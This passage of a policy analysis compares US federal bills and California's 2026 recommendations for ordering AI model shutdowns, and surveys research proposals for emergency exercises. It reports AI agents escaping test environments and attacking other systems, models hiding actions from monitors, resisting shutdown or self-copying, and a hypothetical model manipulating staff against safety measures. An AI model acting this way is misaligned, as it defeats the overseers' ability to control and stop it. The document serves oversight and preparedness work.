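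Thierer raises free-speech concerns about any mandatory kill switch over an information technology. *Reason* recalls a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because centralised control might create a single point of failure. The comparison is only partly apt, because the company would carry out each order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not hold a switch or have direct access to developers' servers. Misuse of the legal power is a more serious worry, especially as the definition of loss of control is loose and orders have no expiry date.

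The bill's printed text is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. That weighs against the concern, also reported by *Reason*, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. Thierer's remaining objection, that American rules would not bind Chinese developers, applies to nearly every proposal for domestic AI regulation. Its weight here depends on the cost of compliance, which should be modest for a company that already needs to be able to switch its products off.

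### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model, which covers training runs and unreleased models. The power applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it has no revenue or customers.

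Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act before an incident on finding a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to be helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The government could therefore act earlier than under the Kill Switch Act, but only against much greater dangers. For example, a model caught hiding its actions from a monitor could justify an order under the Kill Switch Act, while the FRONTIER Act would also require the Secretary to show that a catastrophe could follow.

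An order would normally go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts for at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
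4. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts for 90 days and is renewable on a fresh finding.

No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company could therefore spend about six weeks under an order before a judge considered the evidence. If the provisional order lapsed without a final order, no judge would consider the evidence at all. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would review final orders and could set aside any that were arbitrary or unlawful.

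The FRONTIER Act has more careful rules than the Kill Switch Act for ending an order. Each order must state a timetable for compliance and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the danger has passed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. But the Act does not require officials to check that the model has stopped.

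An order would usually also cover modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer to continue, which might include a cloud company. To comply, the developer would need an accurate list of these derived models and where they were running. The Act does not require the developer to prepare this list, or any other means of stopping, in advance.

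### How the FRONTIER Act could still lead to drills

The FRONTIER Act would require "large" frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. As under SB 53, the framework must cover the response to critical safety incidents. SB 53 leaves the content to the company, but the FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to do this for every subject in the framework.

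A requirement for a tested shutdown procedure and a yearly exercise would fit easily under incident response. Because the developer must implement the framework as well as write it, a company would have only a weak argument that the phrase "information relating to how" it responds lets the regulations govern its description and not its conduct. The Under Secretary would therefore have a firmer basis for requiring exercises than the Secretary of Homeland Security would have under the Kill Switch Act, and could include tabletop exercises as easily as technical tests. But the Under Secretary could also issue regulations that don't mention a shutdown.

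Outside auditors would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. They would have access to personnel and systems as well as documents, so they could more easily ask to watch a shutdown than auditors could have under SB 1047. For the largest developers, government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would also judge whether the framework was good enough, and could recommend drills.

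The reporting duty is also better suited to exercises than the one in the Kill Switch Act. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and loss of control counts as one even if nobody is hurt. The exemption for behaviour during an evaluation applies only to a separate category of incident, which covers deceptive models. A company that lost control of a model during a drill would therefore probably have to report it, although the Act does not define "loss of control".

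Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools for making companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". For example, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order to have a broken shutdown mechanism fixed if it posed no imminent risk of catastrophe, even though it would make a later emergency much worse.

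If Congress passed both bills as written, they would partly conflict. One section of the FRONTIER Act would make the Act's orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. Homeland Security might still be able to act on lesser incidents, but its power to act in the most serious cases would be in doubt. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence to the Kill Switch Act that expressly refers to the section.

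### Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI Act

Under Anthropic's draft, according to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model's release or use, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The harm thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk must be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts says none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed involved harm on that scale. But the test is whether such harm is likely soon, so a small incident that revealed a much larger danger could meet it.

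Requiring a judge's prior approval would address much of Thierer's concern about abuse, but it would add a step when hours may matter. Judges can act quickly when necessary, so the delay might come mostly from the government having to gather evidence about a model it doesn't run. An exercise involving Commerce officials, government lawyers and a developer could measure that delay beforehand. Baker Botts mentions no such exercise among the draft's requirements, which include risk tests, safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. The evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

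Anthropic would probably be a target of such orders, so it has an obvious interest in a high threshold and a slow procedure. It also proposed requiring itself to undergo outside reviews and report incidents. Anthropic based the draft on a framework that would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget criterion would cover a heavily funded laboratory that doesn't sell anything yet.

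The SAFE AI Act is the least settled of the four proposals. Its sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement does not identify who would hold that authority or mention court approval. Maloy argues that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, and that someone outside the company should check it. A demonstration of the stop mechanism would fit that principle, but the announcement does not propose one.

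### Could a state still require exercises?

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law on the same subject. A state may be more willing than Congress to require drills, and the federal bills differ widely in how they would treat such a state requirement.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models, and the ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would almost certainly have preempted any state duty to maintain or test a training shutdown. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Steinhauser,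 who later backed the Kill Switch Act, told Roll Call (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, assessment by outsiders, and incident reporting. Holding a shutdown exercise falls into none of these categories, so a state such as California could apparently still require one. But it apparently could not make the developer show that the exercise had gone well, because requiring an independent observer would look like outside assessment and requiring the results would look like disclosure. A developer might object even if the state required only the exercise, since another clause protects state rules on the *use* of AI only if they place no substantive obligations on developers.

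The sponsors intend to displace existing state laws. In a Q&A about the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize". Losing SB 53 would matter little for shutdown exercises, because it requires none, and a drill that a company had promised in its published framework would become enforceable under federal law instead. State attorneys general who opted in could still sue over a broken promise.

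Anthropic's draft would override some state laws in the same three areas, according to Baker Botts. The Kill Switch Act contains no general preemption clause, so states could require tests of the mechanism that the federal rule would mandate. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would also leave room for stricter state laws.

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals had become law by December 1, 2026. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the Kill Switch Act among the bills under consideration but reported no action on it since its introduction. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that Obernolte told an audience in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December.

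Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state could require witnessed exercises after all if that change survives. The other reported changes would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. They did not include a duty to rehearse a shutdown.

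Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will be friendlier to such bills. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, who has dismissed calls for AI regulation, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sees signs that "kill switches" might attract majorities of that size, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls.

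Moran and Beyer are two of the three co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which plans to help write and advance AI bills. Beyer has said that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still seeking advice on its text, so the bill is the easiest of the four proposals to amend. Requiring a shutdown exercise would take only a few more lines in its section on safety frameworks.

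## What would California's 2026 recommendations require?

California's recommendations of November 2026 go further towards testing than any of the federal proposals. They would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and independent bodies would test the shutdown procedures periodically. The state could also order a shutdown. Press accounts don't mention any requirement for a company's own staff to rehearse. The recommendations would not be binding unless the Legislature enacted them.

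The recommendations appear in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report from the state's Government Operations Agency dated November 16. Governor Newsom released it in Washington two days later, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The September order

Newsom commissioned the report in an executive order on September 18. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the technology could kill everyone. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures Newsom wanted to study, including a kill switch, had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed two years earlier.

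The order told the Government Operations Agency to convene experts, consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and recommend changes to state law by mid-November. It did not itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists four changes the agency had to consider. One was a kill switch whose "efficacy" an independent verification organization (IVO) would have to check "on an ongoing basis". The others were to station an IVO inside each frontier company, to have IVOs check the safety documents that companies already file, and to add loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

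The kill switch wording is stricter than anything in the federal bills. "Efficacy" means the switch must work, so a well-written procedure would not be enough, and "ongoing" rules out a single demonstration. An IVO with staff on site would also be well placed to check whether a company had stopped using a model internally, which outsiders can hardly observe.

Four experts advised on the report: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. They know technology and its regulation well, but their official biographies mention no experience running emergency exercises, so that experience would have had to come from the Office of Emergency Services.

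### What "demonstrate" and "verified" would mean

The two main descriptions of the plan's shutdown duty differ in strength. CalMatters's story on the report's release says that developers of large AI systems would have to "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies". The Governor of California's official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down. A protocol is a written procedure, and an IVO could verify one by reading it and interviewing a few engineers. On its own, the announcement's wording is weaker than the September order.

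A more detailed account suggests that the agency intended actual tests. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, reports that independent technical bodies would have to test the containment procedures periodically to check that an advanced model could not resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. This is a translated, second-hand summary, so it is weak evidence of the exact wording, but it fits the September order's requirement for ongoing verification.

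If that account is right, paperwork would not be enough, because finding out whether a model resists shutdown requires running it and trying to stop it. Testers could do this with an isolated copy on a few test machines, without interrupting customers or a real training run. Such a test would address the danger specific to AI but could still miss ordinary faults in scripts and contact lists. Finding those requires a test on the systems in use, with the people who would be on duty.

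The duty would cover training as well as deployment, and it would cover training more clearly than the Kill Switch Act does. Al Bayan reports that the protocols would include halting training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to systems. Developers would also have to prepare the protocols with their cloud providers, which SB 1047 did not require. It is less clear whether the duty would cover internal deployment. "Restricting access" could include cutting off a company's own employees and automated tools, but a developer's lawyer might read it as meaning customers only.

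The IVOs would have considerable influence over how hard the tests are. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, the state would set baseline standards and licensed IVOs would turn them into testing procedures. If the state's standard said only that a developer must be able to stop its models, one IVO might require a live stop every quarter and another might accept a yearly meeting. The IVOs would assess developers continuously, with sufficient access to the models, and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state would therefore learn of a failed shutdown test even if the developer wanted to conceal it. The accounts do not mention whether the findings would be made public.

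Sources also differ on who would have to comply. In the announcement, the governor promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", but CalMatters reports that the shutdown demonstration would apply only to developers of large AI systems. The narrower version is more plausible because a start-up adapting someone else's small model would have little to demonstrate.

### From a warning to a shutdown order

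If a developer's agents got into the control systems of several water utilities and were still active, the developer would have first responsibility for containing them as soon as it discovered the problem. The plan would also require it to notify the state within 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. Even 24 hours could be too slow for an intrusion that spreads in minutes, so the state would depend on the developer to report early or on someone else to notice.

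State officials could intervene if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News. Like the FRONTIER Act, the plan would let officials act before anyone had been hurt. "Catastrophic" presumably means roughly what it does in SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Loss of human control seems broader. If it does not also require a likely catastrophe, it could cover an agent that has escaped but done little damage so far.

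Officials would also have to conclude that the developer had failed to act. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* refers to a developer that "cannot or will not contain" the danger, while CalMatters mentions only companies that refuse. This difference matters because an order could overcome a refusal but would not help a company that has tried and failed to stop its model. The state would then need to give orders to someone else, most likely the cloud company that runs the machines. The accounts mention cloud companies only as partners in the developer's protocol and do not say whether the state could command them directly.

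Earlier test results would help officials judge whether a developer had failed. If a company had shown an IVO in March that it could cut off its agents within ten minutes, but in June they were still running two hours into a shutdown, officials would know that something had gone wrong. Without the March result, they would have to rely on the company's own estimate of how long a shutdown should take.

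The order would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and Al Bayan reports that a complete shutdown would be a last resort. In the water-utility case, suspending the agents' access to outside networks might be enough. Officials could choose that option only if the developer could carry it out without a full shutdown, so a test of only a full shutdown would not show them whether the milder measures work.

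The order would take effect at once and remain in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. This is a compromise between Anthropic's draft, which requires a judge's prior approval, and the FRONTIER Act, which postpones almost all court review until a final order. California's approach allows a stop without a long wait for a hearing, but a mistaken order could shut down a widely used service for hours or days before a judge looked at the evidence.

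The state would have to rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. Accounts of the plan don't mention a fixed time limit on orders, which the FRONTIER Act has, or a penalty for disobeying them, which any bill would presumably add.

After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. Emergency managers do much the same after exercises, but under the plan as reported, the Office would do it only after a real emergency. It could learn many of the same lessons from a drill without waiting for an emergency, such as how long officials need to assess the evidence and whether they have a phone number that reaches the developer at night.

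A California order would also have practical limits. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Many of the largest developers are headquartered in California, so the state could give them orders, but much of their hardware is elsewhere. A court might have to decide how far a Californian official can control a data centre in Texas.

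### The power to cap automated AI research

The plan also includes a slower intervention, in which the state could limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. A limit would act as a partial stop on internal deployment. To comply, a company would have to know which of its research jobs use AI agents and be able to reduce them without halting everything else. It could also test this ability in advance.

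The state would have the power to impose a cap but would not use it at first. AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom: Call a Special Session on AI Safety*, quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wants lawmakers to impose one now because it fears that waiting for clear danger would mean acting too late.

### How developers and others responded

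Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. His reported comments do not mention the shutdown order. Anthropic might well disagree with the report on that point, since its own federal draft would require a judge's approval first. OpenAI is in a more awkward position because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in the same week over cyberattacks by its agents.

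Safety advocates were more supportive. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the report "excellent" and praised its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also wanted the state to act immediately. Newsroom America took these comments from the governor's press releases, so they don't show how widely people support the plan.

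Some doubts concern the plan's scope. CalMatters notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out automated discrimination, job losses and threats to children's safety or mental health. The coauthors reply that a system of accredited auditors would make it easier to evaluate models for those harms later. A power to shut down a service used by millions of people is easier to defend, though, when it applies only to the gravest dangers.

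A federal law could also undo part of the plan. If the July text of the FRONTIER Act passed, California might still be able to require that developers can stop a model, but not that they prove it to an IVO or report incidents faster. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum.

### The draft bills

On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. He said a new administration would also "land that plane", but five or six months later, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

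The legislative calendar makes his timetable unrealistic. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that all pending bills died when the two-year session ended on November 30. The new Legislature meets for about two hours on December 7, mostly to organise itself, then recesses until January 4, the day Xavier Becerra takes over as governor.

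Becerra has promised to move quickly. In November he said he would work with the Legislature to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. His list does not include a requirement to run shutdown tests, but he has also said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", which suggests he would want an outsider to check any such test.

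On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the recommendations. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions two state senators with relevant proposals. Josh Becker wants to regulate the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Neither description mentions shutdown, though McNerney's proposal would be a natural place for it. Legislators cannot introduce new bills until December 7, so there has been no vote.

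The verb in the eventual bill will largely determine whether California requires a test. If developers had to "maintain a verified protocol", an IVO could simply approve a document. A requirement to "demonstrate" a shutdown would mean some kind of trial, but perhaps only once and on a system of the company's choosing. To match the September order, the bill would have to require repeated checks that the switch works. To go further and require a rehearsal, it would have to specify that the company's own staff take part, how often they do so, and whether they must stop real systems.

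Newsom also plans to issue another executive order in the week of December 7 so that state agencies can begin preparing before the bills pass. An executive order could not give California the power to shut down a model, but it could have the Office of Emergency Services work through a mock shutdown order with a volunteer developer, which would probably not require a new law.

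## What exercises have policy researchers and safety institutes called for?

Policy researchers have called for AI emergency exercises since at least 2024, but mostly for discussion-based ones. Four proposals explicitly recommend exercises. Somani and colleagues addressed part of their advice to AI developers, and Zhang and colleagues wrote mainly for Chinese regulators. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) addresses the US federal government, and *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of emergency plans. None of the four recommendations on exercises would place a legal duty on developers, and none mentions stopping a running model.

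| Proposal | Subject of the exercise | Participants | Frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | The company's escalation protocol | AI developers | "Regular" | Advice to developers |
| Wasil and colleagues | The government's crisis response | US federal agencies | "Regular" | Advice to government |
| Zhang and colleagues | Past incidents and near-misses, as tabletops | AI companies, computing providers and government agencies | "Regular" | Advice to companies and government |
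| Mengesha | Scenarios from a shared library, as tabletops | Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies | "Regular" | Part of a proposed registry that could start with volunteers |

"Regular" could mean every month or every other year. A bill that copied the word would let each company choose the interval unless a regulator set one.

### Practising the alarm

In a RAND study, Somani and colleagues follow a loss-of-control emergency from detection through escalation to containment. They define such an emergency as one in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

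The researchers consider detection weak at present. Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and what the best warning signs are. Most warnings would come from developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders seldom check, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The researchers recommend that governments agree with developers on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments track large computing resources.

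Escalation means passing a warning from whoever notices a problem to people who can act on it. The study calls for regular training exercises to ensure that a developer's escalation protocols are effective. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory incident reporting, and that they give developers' employees channels for disclosure and protect those who use them.

The recommendations call for developers to prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, but they include no exercise for that stage. A company could therefore follow them by practising how a worried engineer reaches the chief executive, without ever testing the command the chief executive would give. It would be sensible to continue the exercise until something actually stops, since an escalation protocol has arguably not proved effective before then, but the recommendation does not ask for this.

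A possible reason for the omission is that Somani and colleagues think containing a loss of control will require advances in technical AI safety, and that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough. Companies can't usefully rehearse techniques that don't exist yet, but they already have commands for ending training jobs and cutting off users, and they could practise using those now.

### Drills for government agencies

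Wasil and colleagues began with three plausible scenarios: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor, and the discovery by users of a way around a public model's safeguards that helps them develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the federal government would detect and respond to the threat, and looked for gaps.

The loss-of-control scenario takes place almost entirely inside one company. A new model speeds up the company's AI research about tenfold. Tests suggest it may soon be able to break out of its secure environment and copy itself to a remote data centre, and evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. The company deploys it internally anyway because it fears a less careful competitor will get there first. The model wins employees' trust with useful scientific ideas and helps its allies argue against colleagues who want stronger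 safety measures. A few employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact.

This would make a good exercise script, because the hardest problem is getting anyone to decide that there is an emergency. A facilitator could give two groups of managers the same evidence, tell one group that a competitor is three weeks behind, and compare how long each group takes to order a stop.

The researchers themselves, though, propose regular drills for the government, to check that its "response machinery works in a real crisis". Agencies would then revise their plans to fix any problems the drills exposed. Much of that machinery did not exist in 2024, so the paper also recommends creating it, including a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, auditors stationed inside companies, a dedicated emergency unit, and written plans that specify what would trigger them.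 The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the cybersecurity agency CISA could also interview developers' employees regularly.

A drill might start with an employee's call to the hotline and measure how long the warning takes to reach the President's national security advisers. The recommendation does not specify whether the company would take part. Without the company, the drill would test whether officials could reach a decision, but not whether the company could carry it out.

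The other two scenarios show why exercises should cover more than loss of control. If a foreign government has stolen a model's weights, the stolen copy will keep working even if the developer shuts down every copy it runs. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat protecting weights as part of emergency preparedness. Officials who had practised only for a loss of control might order a shutdown out of habit and lose a useful defensive tool without slowing the thief.

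Later advice to the federal government has been less specific. CNAS (2025), a think tank, urged it to build up "incident response and readiness" for significant AI incidents. It called the administration's AI Action Plan a high-level blueprint that left open questions about implementation and legal authority. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find gaps in legal authority, because participants eventually have to identify the law that permits an order.

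### Replaying incidents and comparing plans

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, first published by Zhang and colleagues in November 2025, follows the four phases of Chinese emergency management: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. It places tabletop exercises under recovery rather than preparedness. After an incident, a company would investigate what failed without punishing those involved, update its safety policies, and then periodically replay the incident so that staff remember what they learned.

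Participants can't dismiss a replay of real events as science fiction, as they might an invented scenario. The break-in at Hugging Face and the other escapes of 2026 provide plenty of examples to use. The drawback is that staff learn to handle emergencies like past ones, which may not prepare them for new kinds. A company that has had no serious incidents would also need to use another company's, which depends on companies sharing information, as the paper separately recommends.

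Exercises are a minor part of this proposal. Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes. They would have Chinese rules require developers to maintain a safety policy with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to test models for catastrophic risks.

Mengesha thinks this emphasis on prevention, which is common among developers and researchers, has left a gap in preparing for failures. Even 99 percent reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. When prevention fails, the developer, its cloud provider, infrastructure operators and government would have to act together, and might be discussing how to do so for the first time.

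The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry", run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Each organisation would file a plan setting out what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, a developer's plan might rely on its cloud provider cutting off hosted copies of a model within an hour, while the provider's plan requires a signed request from the developer's lawyers first. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but the cut-off could be delayed on a Sunday night if no lawyer was available to sign.

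Companies have little incentive to do this work unprompted because the public gets most of the benefit of readiness, while companies bear the cost of slowing down or keeping staff on standby. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would forfeit if one of their declared triggers occurred and they did nothing.

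A minimal registry would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises. One country or a small group of laboratories could start one without waiting for an international agreement.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file detailed responses they lack the capacity or intention to carry out. Tabletop exercises are a poor check on this because no system actually has to be shut down. If the registry also recorded the date and result of each plan's last live test, other participants would know which plans to rely on.

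### An incident law without a drill

In a fifth proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) designed a mandatory US system for frontier models in public use, but it would not require exercises. Ortega modelled the system on incident rules in nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research.

Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not pose national security risks. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could coordinate an emergency containment, investigate the cause, and then require all relevant developers to improve their safety and security procedures.

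Ortega does not list drills among the components, but the definition of an incident would require a developer to report a drill that weakened its case. For example, if the case relied on the developer's ability to cut off a misbehaving model within ten minutes, the developer would have to report a rehearsal that took two hours. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would exclude structured testing from the incidents it covers.

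Companies might respond by avoiding drills or by leaving shutdown times out of their cases. The agency could prevent such omissions by refusing any case without a tested shutdown time, but Ortega's outline doesn't give it the power to reject cases. It could more easily require drills through its power to order improvements, but only after an incident had occurred.

The regime would also leave out much of what a developer may need to stop. Ortega limits it to publicly deployed models, so it would not have covered the model in Wasil and colleagues' first scenario. Ortega does note that companies could in principle write similar cases for internal use.

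### From talking to stopping

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, set out the idea of stopping a model by degrees before any of these proposals did. It borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer imposes on a model after release because the model, or something people are doing with it, has turned out to be dangerous. Corrections range from limiting particular users to withdrawing the model altogether. The graduated measures in the Kill Switch Act follow much the same logic.

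The paper advised developers to keep control over access to their models, to make a dedicated team responsible for corrections and incident plans, and to agree with customers in advance that access may be restricted. Such agreements make live exercises easier, since a customer whose contract permits a brief interruption has less reason to complain about a test. The approach works only where the developer or another supplier controls access, so it does not help with downloaded weights. It also applies to deployed models, so it does not cover a first training run.

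Companies need to rehearse each degree of restriction separately, because a company that is good at suspending one account may not know how to disable a single capability for everyone without breaking the rest of the service.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases the response on an incident's cause as well as its severity. For an accidental loss of control, such as a group of agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, it recommends a circuit-breaker, an automatic interruption designed for a quick reset. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors have similar devices. For an adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally works against its overseers, it recommends deliberate escalation under proper authority. Officials might begin with closer monitoring and go as far as shutting down networks or even power supplies.

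The distinction also helps identify what a company or government could test for real. A circuit-breaker that resets quickly is well suited to a live exercise because a successful test causes only minutes of disruption. No government is going to switch off a national power grid for practice, so officials can rehearse the upper steps of the escalation, where a mistake would do the most harm, only on paper or in simulation. Gruetzemacher expects decision-makers to be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know that the resulting harm would be manageable. They could estimate that harm through an exercise that traced the effects on hospitals and food supplies.

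Restarting is also dangerous. Gruetzemacher separates containment from "threat neutralization", which must come before anyone lifts the restrictions because a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other machines. A drill that ended when the chips went idle would omit this step. In a better drill, the organizers would hide a harmless dummy process in the cluster beforehand and see whether the team found it before restoring service.

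The framework uses the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is much stricter than the RAND study's definition. A model that its developer can switch off in ten minutes would not count as out of control, so most company drills would practise preventing a loss of control. A plan that took effect only after control was lost would start too late for those drills.

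*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what a stop should achieve. This research agenda came out of a meeting in May that drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing AI agents includes "interruptibility" among its ten principles, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

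The guidance under that principle concerns design. Developers should put the stop mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning process, give it system-level privileges, and let operators slow or isolate an agent before terminating it. Whoever controls the computing environment, whether the customer or a cloud company, is responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary. The guidance does not call for exercises, but a test could follow the four verbs in the definition. Engineers would pause an agent halfway through a task, give it a different one, stop it, and then try to restore everything it had changed. Restoration would usually be the hardest step, because some effects, such as an email that a customer has already read, cannot be reversed.

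The Singapore Consensus also contains a good argument for exercises, although it does not present it as one. It observes that building systems that can withstand disruption benefits from repeated attempts, but that there are few opportunities to make them. An exercise creates another opportunity without waiting for a disaster.

### Exercises already held

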